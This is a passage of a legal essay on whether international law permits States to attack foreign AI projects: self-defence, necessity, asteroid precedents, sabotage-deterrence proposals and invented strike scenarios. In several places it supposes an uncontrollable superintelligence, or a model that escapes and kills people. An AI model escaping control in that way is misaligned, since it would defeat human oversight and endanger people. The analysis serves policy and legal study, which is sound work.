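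Governments took genocide seriously in 2005 but still held back, many of them because they distrusted the powerful States that would decide when to intervene. The advocate may answer that extinction is far worse than genocide, but a larger claimed danger gives these governments no reason to trust those States more.

That distrust is also reasonable when the danger is a forecast. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges States to address the risk of extinction from AI. Yet they acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus on how large the risk is, and that most experts who warn of it do not call it highly probable but consider it too unclear to dismiss.

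Suppose one government estimates a 20 per cent chance that a project will end in extinction and a 1 per cent chance that bombing it will start a nuclear war. Another government puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent and the chance of nuclear war at 5 per cent. The first will regard the attack as a rescue, and the second will regard it as a reckless gamble with its own citizens' lives. If the first attacks, it acts on its own estimates, and everyone else bears the consequences. It also decides for everyone who might have benefited from the technology.

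The States that spoke for humanity at the 1995 hearings argued their case to the Court rather than imposing their judgment in this way. Weeramantry quotes a lawyer for Solomon Islands, who told the Court that one does not get the chance to plead for "the survival of humanity" every day. The United Kingdom and the United States argued the other side after him.

A government could avoid the problem by invoking its own State's survival rather than humanity's. If AI kills everyone, that State's people die too, and the government needs no one else's authority to defend them. This is the stronger legal argument, but the appeal to humanity adds nothing to it.

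The government is then in the same position as any other State that fears for its existence, and Article 51 still requires an armed attack. If the danger alone were enough, all 193 members of the United Nations would simultaneously gain the right to attack, and each could act on it whether or not the others thought it wise.

### Duties of prevention and cooperation

The Court again addressed a danger on this scale in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. The General Assembly had asked what States must do to protect the climate, and what follows if they fail. The Court wrote in paragraph 456 that these questions concerned "an existential problem of planetary proportions" that imperils all forms of life (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). Judge Iwasawa Yuji, then the Court's president, called climate change an "urgent and existential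 threat", according to *Climate*, an article from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe.

The judges unanimously found that customary law imposes on States a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment and a duty to cooperate in good faith to that end. The duty of prevention requires States to act with due diligence, meaning the care that one can reasonably expect of them, and to use "all means at their disposal". The duty covers activities within a State's own jurisdiction or control, so it requires a government to restrain its own polluters but does not authorise it to attack a neighbour's power stations.

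The Court also held that States owe these duties to the international community as a whole (*erga omnes*), because all States have a common interest in shared goods such as the atmosphere. Any State may therefore hold another responsible for a breach, even if it has suffered no injury itself. This is the closest the opinion comes to one State acting for everyone. Under paragraph 443, an uninjured State may demand that the breach stop and that the offender promise not to repeat it. It may also seek reparation for the victims, but not for itself.

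The Court took these rules from the International Law Commission's articles on State responsibility. The same articles allow countermeasures, in which an injured State suspends some of its own obligations to make the offender comply. The articles expressly exclude the use of force as a countermeasure.

An advocate can fairly object that the climate opinion is a weak test. The General Assembly had not asked about force, so the Court's silence on it is not a ruling. Climate change also comes from emissions in nearly every country over many decades, so no single attack could stop it, whereas a handful of data centres might account for much of the danger from AI. Still, the Court did not treat an existential danger as a reason for exceptional legal powers. It wrote that international law has an "important but ultimately limited role" in solving climate change, and that a lasting solution needs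 human will and wisdom.

Druzin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI, starting from the precautionary principle. Under the influential wording of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. They argue that the principle has spread from environmental law to public health and hazardous technologies, and that the alarm among leading AI experts is enough for it to apply.

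They then combine the principle with the right to life, which forbids States to kill people arbitrarily and also obliges them to protect people. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to natural disasters, so the threat need not come from a human being. It can also cross borders. The UN Human Rights Committee requires States to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if no one has yet died. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but it can require a government to control them.

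A government must assess the danger and put an effective legal framework in place. For hazardous activities such as running a waste site near homes, courts have required rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form AI regulation should take. They also argue that precaution requires States to cooperate. In 2001, for example, an international tribunal ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant.

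The paper's argument is plausible, but courts have not settled several of its steps. The paper cites a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which noted that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The 2025 climate opinion treats precaution as a guide to interpreting environmental duties, which supports the argument only in part.

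They also rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the Human Rights Committee considered the threat that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait islanders in ten to fifteen years. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government accused of neglecting the danger from AI could also argue that it still had time to act, at least if it was already addressing the danger.

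Even if Druzin and colleagues are right at every step, the duty falls on the government of the territory where the project is located. Other States could complain that it had failed in that duty, but that would not entitle them to bomb the project. Similarly, the International Health Regulations oblige States to detect and report dangerous outbreaks, but they do not authorise anyone to attack a foreign laboratory that handles viruses carelessly.

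On a weaker reading, the precautionary principle justifies protective measures without requiring them. Druzin and colleagues give examples from trade law. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when it sets its health policy. A government could invoke that standard to keep a risky AI product out of its own market. But the ruling concerned trade restrictions, and a respected minority opinion would not satisfy the strict standard that the Court applied to the use of force in self-defence in *Oil Platforms*.

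The right to life also protects the people who work in the data centre or live near it. In General Comment No. 36, the same document that requires States to respond to foreseeable threats, the Human Rights Committee wrote that a State violates the right to life of anyone it kills in an act of aggression.

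## The plea of necessity and the case of an asteroid

An advocate who accepts that Article 51 does not cover a dangerous AI project can instead invoke the plea of necessity, which excuses a State for breaking an obligation when nothing else would avert a grave and imminent peril. The plea does not require an armed attack or any wrongdoing by the State that suffers from the breach. It is distinct from the requirement that self-defence be necessary. Lawyers have already considered whether the plea would apply to another danger that could kill everyone, a large asteroid on course for Earth.

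### The conditions

The International Law Commission set out the plea in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on State responsibility. A State may rely on it only if:

- it acts to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril;
- its act is the only way to protect that interest;
- the act does not seriously harm an essential interest of the States to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole;
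- the obligation does not itself rule out the plea; and
- the State did not contribute to the emergency.

Article 26 adds that neither necessity nor any of the other excuses in the same chapter covers the breach of a peremptory norm.

Under Article 25, unlike Article 51, a government could plead the survival of humanity directly, without relying on the danger to its own State. The Commission explained that the essential interest may belong to the State, its people or the international community as a whole. But Article 25 also takes into account harm that the act itself could do to the international community, for instance if bombing an AI project started a nuclear war. The interest being protected must outweigh all others on a reasonable assessment, not only in the opinion of the acting State.

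In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and spilled large amounts of oil. When other measures failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It pointed to the extreme danger but offered no legal justification, and no State protested. The International Law Commission cites the incident when discussing necessity, and it is probably the closest precedent for bombing a dangerous object that is not attacking anyone. The precedent applies less well to a data centre, because the *Torrey Canyon* was a wreck and did not lie on another State's territory.

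Governments have also abused the plea of necessity. When Germany invaded Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914, its Chancellor told the Reichstag that necessity knows no law. The Commission cited this as perhaps the classic case of abuse, and it kept the conditions for the plea narrow to prevent more.

### How certain the danger must be

The leading judgment on the plea is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), about a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary had agreed to the project in a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia. In 1989 it suspended its part of the work and later abandoned it, pleading necessity because it feared environmental damage.

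The Court accepted that customary law recognises the plea of necessity in exceptional cases, but held that the State invoking it is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. Hungary did not meet them. The Court was not convinced that stopping work was the only option, given the labour and money already spent on the dams and the availability of other ways to deal with any problems. Hungary had also helped to bring about the situation it complained of.

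The Court's statement about future dangers matters more for AI. It wrote that a far-off peril can still count as imminent if the evidence already establishes it and the delay does not make it "any less certain and inevitable". A danger that is merely possible therefore does not meet the test.

The Commission softened this slightly. It recognised that informed experts often disagree about scientific dangers, and it accepted some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. An advocate could argue that this must be enough, because nobody can be certain of an extinction beforehand and nobody will be left to confirm it afterwards. That is a fair objection to any test that requires certainty. But knowing that a dam will fail without knowing when is different from having experts disagree about whether it is unsafe, and the dispute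 about superintelligence is mostly of the second kind.

### Why the plea does not cover force against a State

Even if the danger were certain, Article 26 would still be an obstacle to the plea, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm. The advocate may answer that not all unlawful force is aggression, and that one precise strike on a nearly empty building falls short of it. Scholars disagree about whether the whole ban on force is peremptory or only its core. However, the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists the bombardment of another State's territory as an example and rules out any justification for aggression.

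The Commission had another reason, which does not depend on peremptory norms. It did not intend Article 25 to cover conduct that other rules already regulate, and it singled out the use of force as an example. The Charter has its own provisions on when a State may use force in an emergency. If a State that failed the test in Article 51 could plead necessity instead, the requirement of an armed attack would mean very little. The Commission knew that States had occasionally used the plea to excuse military action abroad, particularly when claiming humanitarian intervention, but it left the legality of such intervention outside the article.

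An advocate might prefer an older incident. In 1837 British forces entered United States territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a vessel carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada. The two governments later agreed that a "strong overpowering necessity" could justify such an act. Lawyers usually cite the *Caroline* as a case of self-defence, but the Commission thought that it involved necessity. It also noted that the law on the use of force then, a century before the Charter, had a quite different basis.

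In 1996, Judge Weeramantry rejected necessity as a ground for using nuclear weapons, but he was writing about *Kriegsraison*, a different doctrine that is also called necessity. Some older writers, especially in Germany, held that the laws of war stop binding a State when only a breach can save it from extreme danger. Weeramantry pointed out that this doctrine dates from a time when armies followed usages, not binding laws, and he cited three war crimes cases from the 1940s in which tribunals rejected it. He wrote that, applied to nuclear weapons, it "opens the door to revenge, massive devastation" and even genocide.

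Weeramantry was considering nuclear retaliation for an unlawful act of war and did not discuss the plea now found in Article 25, so that part of his dissent does not rule out necessity as an excuse for a nuclear explosion in empty space. It does count against using necessity to excuse an attack on civilians, and the Commission's view on that point is close to his. Some humanitarian treaties exclude the plea expressly, and others do so by implication, because States wrote them for emergencies.

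### Green's five routes

The most developed legal argument from human survival concerns asteroids. In *Planetary Defense*, Green asked whether a State could lawfully use a nuclear explosion to divert or destroy an asteroid before it hit Earth. Governments had begun to take the risk more seriously after a meteoroid exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured more than a thousand people.

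The main legal obstacle to using a nuclear bomb against an asteroid is the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion" in space. Some lawyers have argued that the treaty would not apply, because it covers only places under a State's jurisdiction or control, and nobody controls an asteroid. Green replied that the State would control the spacecraft carrying the bomb. He concluded that the treaty probably forbids the mission, though three nuclear powers, including China, are not parties to it.

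The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is less clear. It bans States from placing nuclear weapons in orbit around Earth, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space. Koplow (2024) points out in *Planetary Defense* that a bomb that flew straight to its target and exploded a short distance from it might do none of these things.

Green did not claim that the threat of extinction suspends these treaties. He looked for a recognised legal way around them and examined five.

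A State could lawfully withdraw from either treaty, but by the time withdrawal took effect it might be too late to stop the asteroid. The Outer Space Treaty lets a party leave on twelve months' notice without giving a reason. The Test Ban Treaty requires three months' notice and a decision by the State itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Green also found it alarming that nuclear powers might leave such important treaties unilaterally. An advocate of attacks on AI projects cannot rely on withdrawal, because the Charter has no withdrawal clause and the ban on force would bind States as custom even if they left.

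The parties could instead agree to suspend the treaties for as long as the mission lasted. Green liked that the decision would come from something close to humanity as a whole, and the treaties would apply again afterwards. But the treaties had 125 and 107 parties when he wrote, and a single refusal would block the suspension. For an AI project, the relevant consent is that of the State where the project is located. If that State freely agreed to a foreign operation against a rogue company, the operation would not violate its territory, but a government that wants the project to continue will not agree.

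Nearly everyone who had written about asteroids and the law believed that self-defence would justify the mission. Green disagreed. He read the 1996 opinion rather generously, as a conclusion that nuclear use may be lawful in extreme self-defence, but he did not think self-defence could also excuse a breach of the test ban. Self-defence is an exception to the ban on using force against States, and blowing up an asteroid does not breach that ban, so the exception does not apply. According to the Commission, self-defence can excuse breaches of certain other rules, but only where those breaches are related to a use of force that Article 2(4) would otherwise forbid.

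Green added that asteroids "neither are 'armed' nor 'attacking'", and that an impact months or years away might not be imminent enough for self-defence. He therefore could not rely on the opinion, although the danger he had in mind could end human life. His argument would not fully apply to AI, because an air strike on a data centre is force against a State. Self-defence would then at least be the right exception to discuss, though it would still require an armed attack.

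The Security Council offers a better route. It may act against a "threat to the peace", and Green thought that an asteroid on a collision course could arguably be one, although the Council has largely avoided describing natural disasters that way. UN members must carry out the Council's binding decisions, and their Charter obligations prevail over those under other treaties. The Council could therefore probably authorise the explosion despite the test ban. Koplow notes that it could also limit the number and type of weapons, the States taking part and the time allowed. But a permanent member that suspected a military pretext could veto the mission, just as it could veto action against an AI project.

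Green found necessity the most appealing option for a State acting alone. A large asteroid impact clearly threatens an essential interest, and a smaller one that devastated a region might do so too. Under the 1997 judgment, an impact could be years away and still count as imminent if scientists were confident enough that it would happen. A nuclear explosion would have to be the only effective way to divert the asteroid, or very clearly offer the best chance of doing so. Diverting it would also protect other States' interests rather than harm them.

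Green's version of the plea of necessity would not excuse testing a nuclear device for use against an asteroid, or stationing bombs in space in case one appeared. He welcomed this limit because a government could use the same preparations to threaten its enemies.

Koplow is less convinced and writes that none of the recognised excuses, including necessity, seems "quite applicable". The Test Ban Treaty already provides for extraordinary events by allowing withdrawal on three months' notice, so a court might refuse to let a State skip the notice by pleading necessity. But it is hard to believe that the parties meant to forbid a rescue whenever an asteroid was less than three months away, so Green seems to have the better case on this point.

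He still did not want States to depend on the plea, because one or a few governments would be invoking it on their own assessment, at the last moment and with no settled procedure. He proposed that States agree on a narrow exception in advance. It would cover only missions launched from Earth against an asteroid that scientists had identified and verified, and it would require approval by qualified majorities of both independent experts and member States.

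Green worried most that a government would decide the law no longer mattered because the planet was at stake. He quoted a Russian space institute that thought any legal ban would "naturally be lifted" in such a case, and he believed this attitude would do enormous damage to the rule of law.

### What the space agencies' lawyers concluded

National space agencies coordinate their plans for asteroids through the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, created in 2014. Its legal working group noted in a report, summarised in Leiden Law Blog's *Impact of an asteroid on Earth*, that consent, distress and necessity might each excuse the use of a nuclear device. Distress is an odd candidate because the Commission confined it to officials saving their own lives or the lives of people in their care, such as a pilot who lands without permission in a storm.

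The working group expected all three excuses to be very difficult to apply. Governments may disagree about whether a peril is grave or imminent, and one State's consent does not excuse a breach towards other States. Relying on these excuses regularly could also weaken international law. According to Koplow, the group preferred to go through the Security Council. Like Green, it wanted States to agree on specific rules before an emergency.

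Even if necessity excused a State for breaking a treaty, that would not settle who pays if the mission went wrong. Leiden Law Blog gives the example of a failed mission that sends the asteroid into one country instead of another. Under the Liability Convention, a State is liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if it took every precaution. The Commission's Article 27 leaves open whether a State that successfully pleads necessity must compensate others for their losses.

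### When 2024 YR4 was an imminent peril

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and estimated it to be 40 to 90 metres across. An object of about that size exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 and, as Koplow recounts, flattened 80 million trees. NASA's estimate of the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 reached about 3.1 per cent on 18 February 2025 and had fallen below 0.01 per cent about a week later.

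The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit Earth often rises before it falls. Early observations leave a long range of points through which the asteroid might pass on the day. Suppose this range is 1,000,000 kilometres long and includes Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres across. If every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1.3 per cent. Further observations might narrow the range to 400,000 kilometres. If Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent, although the asteroid's path has not changed. As the range shrinks further, the chance will climb towards 100 per cent if Earth stays inside it, or fall to zero if Earth drops out.

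On 18 February the possible damage was grave, since the asteroid could have destroyed much of a city, but the odds were about 31 to 1 that it would miss. A State that launched a nuclear device that day could not have called the impact certain. It also could not have called the launch its only option, because it had nearly eight years to learn more. If the estimated chance of impact had climbed to 99 per cent, the peril would immediately have become imminent in the Court's sense, even though the impact would not have come until 2032.

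Even then, a nuclear explosion would have been hard to justify for such a small asteroid. In 2022 NASA changed the course of Dimorphos, which is 160 metres wide, by flying a spacecraft into it. People can also leave a threatened city.

The larger asteroid Apophis, about 340 metres across, followed the same pattern. Koplow reports that observations in 2004 gave it a 2.7 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2029, and that later observations ruled out that impact. Two false alarms are not surprising, because if a hundred asteroids each have a 3 per cent chance of hitting Earth, about ninety-seven will miss.

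A 3 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to an expected loss of 240 million lives, which an advocate of precaution will call intolerable. This is an excellent reason to track the object, and perhaps to build an interceptor. But Article 25 requires a peril that the evidence establishes, and multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss does not establish one. One could argue that the law should be different for extinction, but a State could then excuse almost any breach by describing a catastrophe large enough to offset a tiny probability.

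### From the asteroid to the data centre

Nobody owns or lives on an asteroid, no State may claim one, and a successful mission against it would injure no one. Green therefore did not have to overcome Article 2(4), the most difficult rule for an advocate of attacks on AI projects. A data centre usually belongs to a company, stands on a State's territory and has people working in it. Under Article 25, their lives and the host State's territorial integrity would be among the interests that the attacker must not seriously harm.

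Observatories around the world can also measure an asteroid's position, and their astronomers will calculate nearly the same orbit from the same physics. They would soon expose a government that invented a threat. New observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4 settled within weeks whether it would hit Earth. There is no comparable method for forecasting what a superintelligence would do, so more information may not reduce the disagreement among experts, and a court would have to choose between them.

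No government caused 2024 YR4 to approach Earth, but many have subsidised AI companies, supplied them with chips or competed to host them. Hungary's plea failed partly because Hungary had helped to create its own emergency. A State that had promoted the AI race would face the same objection if its contribution was substantial.

An asteroid also differs from an AI project because it can be stopped only by technical means, while the people in charge of an AI project can decide to stop it. The Commission wrote that the plea fails if other lawful means are available, even if they are more costly or less convenient. While negotiations, sanctions or export controls still had a real prospect of success, an attacker could not show that bombing was the only way to stop the project. If they had all failed, the attacker might be able to show this, but unlike Green's mission, the bombing would still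 be a use of force against a State.

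## Testing the argument on attacks against AI projects

Several writers on AI have predicted that governments will attack AI projects abroad, and some think governments should be ready to do so. These writers often call such attacks self-defence, but they do not base this on the 1996 opinion. Their proposals are still useful for testing the argument because they describe the kinds of attack a government might consider.

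### Who proposes force, and on what ground

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They predicted that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, rather than let the rival turn its lead in AI into lasting military dominance. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They wanted governments to make it more stable by discussing red lines and verifying what each side was building.

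The paper was largely a forecast. Six months later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, added the claim that sabotage could be justified as self-defence. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argued that the State seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that sabotage can be a proportionate response.

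They cite no treaty, judgment or legal scholar for this. They write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, but Article 51 requires an armed attack, and training a model is not obviously one. They also concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change until governments accept sabotage "in the name of self-preservation". Self-preservation is the name of the broad doctrine that the Charter replaced. They may be right about where politics is heading, but their prediction does not show that the law has already changed.

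MAIM also works through threats, and under the 1996 opinion a threat to use force unlawfully is itself unlawful.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and put large groups of AI chips under inspection.

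Article XII of the draft lets a party take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. They can include cyber operations, seizing chips and using military force to destroy AI hardware. The target may be a State that never joined the agreement.

The draft does require any action to be necessary, proportionate, and a last resort. Except in an emergency, sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council should come first. The attacker may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and it must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would review each action.

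Article XII cites Article 51 and "longstanding precedent" as legal authority, and adds that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action. It leaves out the requirement of an armed attack, and neither the article nor its commentary mentions the 1996 opinion. The commentary lists several precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Powerful States sometimes act this way, as these precedents show, but that does not establish that the law allows it, and many lawyers think the 2025 strikes were illegal.

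A treaty could still change the law between its parties, because a State can consent to foreign force on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member State in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It is less clear whether a State can consent years in advance to an attack that it opposes when the time comes, especially since the Charter prevails over other treaties. A State that never signed has not consented. Under Article XV of the draft, even a State that had withdrawn could still be attacked, although its consent would presumably have ended when it left.

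The most direct appeal to humanity's survival is on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which also has its own version of *Article XII* with the same reference to Article 51. The site's page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* says military force may be necessary against a country that insists on building superintelligence. It argues that if any cause could justify limited military action, or even war, "saving the human race ought to qualify". This is close to the second premise of the argument from the 1996 opinion, but it is a moral claim, and the page cites no legal rule to support it.

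### What lawyers have written

In a 2024 chapter in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development. They found it "extremely unlikely" that China's development of AI would amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force, and concluded that the United States therefore could not respond in self-defence.

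But Corn and Jensen also concluded that some sabotage needs no such justification, because many cyber operations, including most that tamper with the data an AI system learns from, do too little damage to count as force. Such an operation may still violate the rule against intervention if it coerces another State in matters that State is entitled to decide for itself. They thought careful planning could avoid this, though they did not recommend any operation.

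A government that only wants to carry out minor sabotage therefore doesn't need the State-survival exception, and Corn and Jensen's argument doesn't support bombing a data centre. They were writing about military and economic competition, but applying their argument to human extinction wouldn't change this, because a larger danger is still not an armed attack.

The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, has added to the legal debate. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen noted that international lawyers broadly agreed the operation was illegal, while many governments reacted mildly or even supported it. They asked whether a "law of self-preservation" might be reawakened. A reply, *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026), called the operation a war of aggression and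 rejected that framing outright.

The mild reactions lend some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that norms will change. The legal case for the war supports it less, because the United States made an argument within Article 51, even if most lawyers reject it. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the United States told the Security Council that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran and was defending both Israel and itself.

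### A checklist for any proposed attack

The preceding legal steps can be put in order as six questions:

1. **Armed attack.** Is the State responding to an armed attack that is under way or, on the wider view of self-defence, imminent? If not, it needs the Security Council's authority or the consent of the State where the target is.
2. **Necessity and proportionality.** Is the strike needed to meet that attack, and is it no larger than the attack calls for?
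3. **Humanitarian law.** Is the target a military one, and does the strike spare civilians as far as the law requires? A strike that passes the first three tests is lawful unless a treaty on the weapon forbids it.
4. **The weapon.** If the strike would break humanitarian law, is the weapon nuclear? The Court was not uncertain about conventional weapons.
5. **Survival.** Does the armed attack threaten the very survival of a State, either the one defending itself or perhaps its ally?
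6. **Evidence.** Can the State prove the facts behind each of its other answers?

A government can rely on the Court's silence only if it is acting in necessary and proportionate self-defence, its nuclear strike would break humanitarian law, and a State's survival is at stake. The three invented cases below differ in how many of these conditions they meet.

### A strike on a data centre in peacetime

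Suppose a company in a country called Borland is training a model in a large data centre. The government of another country, Arland, fears that the model will become a superintelligence that nobody can control. Borland refuses to stop the project, and the Security Council does nothing. Arland destroys the data centre with conventional missiles, killing ten technicians.

The strike fails the first test, because Borland has not attacked anyone and the Security Council has not authorised force. It is therefore unlawful, whatever weapon Arland uses.

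Arland would have a better case if Borland's government planned to use the superintelligence as a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about this scenario, because a State with superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Evidence of a plan to attack would at least let Arland argue that an attack was imminent. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* makes this kind of argument to defend Israel's action against Iran.

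But Hendrycks and Khoja rely mainly on distrust. They write that States cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, so powerful nations will see a rival's sole possession of it as an imminent threat to their existence. Governments may well feel this way, but a legal test based on distrust would treat almost any major weapons programme as an imminent attack, since rivals seldom trust each other's intentions.

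The other danger, loss of control, is harder still to fit into Article 51, because nobody in Borland plans to attack anyone. Those who want to bomb data centres also want to do so while the model is still in training. If the model had already escaped and begun killing people in Arland, harm on the scale of an armed attack would be under way, but lawyers would still have to argue about whether software can commit an armed attack and whether Arland may use force in Borland to stop it.

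Arland's strike would probably also break humanitarian law. The first missile would start an armed conflict between the two countries, so the rules on targeting would apply to the strike. Under those rules, a building is civilian unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A commercial model that might one day kill everyone, including Borland's soldiers, makes no contribution to Borland's military action.

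This is awkward for anyone who mainly fears extinction. A data centre where Borland's army is building a weapon is a plausible military target, but a data centre where a company is carelessly building something nobody can control may remain a civilian building even though it may be far more dangerous.

### The same strike during a war

Now suppose Borland has invaded Arland, and Arland then fires the same missiles at the same data centre. Arland is responding to an armed attack, so it passes the first test.

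It must also show that the strike helps it to resist the invasion. The Lieber Institute's *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy* calls it "firmly settled" that force in self-defence must be necessary to defend against an armed attack. It cites paragraph 41 of the 1996 opinion among its authorities, so here the opinion supports a limit on force. Some lawyers apply the requirement only to a defensive campaign as a whole and leave individual targets to humanitarian law, but the Court looked at particular targets in *Oil Platforms*. Either way, much depends on what the data centre is being used for.

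On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, perhaps by a drone that hit nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the centres there were still not working normally on 11 March.

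Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that, under humanitarian law, a data centre can be a military target if an army uses it to store intelligence, plan operations or run AI systems, or will almost certainly do so in future. It is not enough that its owner has a contract with an army, or that engineers once trained a model there which the army now runs somewhere else. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must presume the building is civilian.

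Iranian state television claimed that the attacks were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy, but as Just Security points out, an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes. The legality of the attacks remained uncertain because there was no public evidence that any army was using the centres. But Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) called them likely war crimes.

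If Borland's army runs its air campaign from the data centre, Arland may attack it, as long as the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Lawyers disagree about how to count that harm when a building also holds civilian servers. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military target. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must take the civilian parts into account and must use a more precise method if one is feasible. On both views, the attacker must consider indirect deaths and injuries, such as those caused when a hospital loses a service it depends on.

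Article XII of the draft treaty is looser than humanitarian law. It directs States to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Humanitarian law forbids an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm, even if the mission cannot succeed without it.

If the data centre only trains a commercial model that Borland's army does not use, it probably remains civilian during the war. Arland cannot make it a military target by pointing to the danger of superintelligence. But if the building is a military target on other grounds, it remains one even if Arland is also glad to see the AI project end.

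The ordinary rules therefore determine whether the wartime strike is lawful. The State-survival exception does not apply, because Arland has not used a nuclear weapon.

### A nuclear strike on a buried facility

In the last case, the invasion is still going on, and Borland has moved the project into a bunker near a large city. Conventional weapons cannot reach the bunker, so Arland uses a nuclear weapon.

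This is far-fetched for now. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the data centres behind the leading AI models are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. But in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney asks whether governments might move AI development into hardened underground sites to protect it. He also lists tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure among the ways a State might try to stop a rival, though he thinks they are much less likely than cyberattacks. He does not discuss whether any of this would be legal.

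If the bunker directs the invasion, it is a military target, and destroying it would help Arland defend itself. The strike would still very probably break humanitarian law. To destroy a deep bunker, a nuclear weapon has to explode at or below the surface, which would throw up large amounts of radioactive debris near a city.

The result now depends on what Borland's invasion threatens. If Borland only wants a disputed border province, Arland's survival is not at stake, and the strike is unlawful under the Court's general finding. If Borland's army is about to conquer all of Arland, the strike falls within the case the Court could not decide, so neither country could cite the opinion as a ruling in its favour.

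Suppose that the invasion is small but the model in the bunker could kill everyone. Arland might argue that the invasion gives it a right of self-defence and that the model puts its survival at stake. This argument is difficult to make because the Court describes a circumstance of self-defence "in which the very survival of a State would be at ...". The natural reading is that the attack itself must threaten the State's survival.

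The requirement of necessity leads to the same result. A nuclear strike that stops a research project does not help push soldiers back across a border, so it is not a response to the attack that gave Arland its right to use force. If Borland planned to use the model to complete its conquest, the two dangers would be connected, but Arland would have to prove that. It could not appeal to humanity's survival instead, because humanity has no right of self-defence under Article 51 for Arland to exercise.

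### How often a warning would be right

In all three cases, Arland has to rely on intelligence about what is happening inside a foreign laboratory. Even good intelligence can be misleading when most suspected projects are harmless.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 AI projects are under suspicion and 1 in 50 is dangerous, so 20 are dangerous and 980 are not. Arland's intelligence service detects 90 per cent of the dangerous projects, which is 18, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, which is 49. Only 18 of the 67 flagged projects, or about 27 per cent, are dangerous. If Arland bombed all 67, it would destroy 49 harmless projects and miss two dangerous ones.

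A second warning helps a good deal if it is independent of the first. If another service with the same accuracy checked the 67 flagged projects, about 87 per cent of those it also flagged would be dangerous. But two services that rely on the same informant or satellite pictures will tend to make the same mistakes. The Court had a similar worry about the press reports in *Oil Platforms*.

The answer also depends on the share of projects that are dangerous. If 1 in 10 projects were dangerous, a single warning would be right 67 per cent of the time, and if 1 in 2 were, about 95 per cent. Experts disagree about this share more than any other figure.

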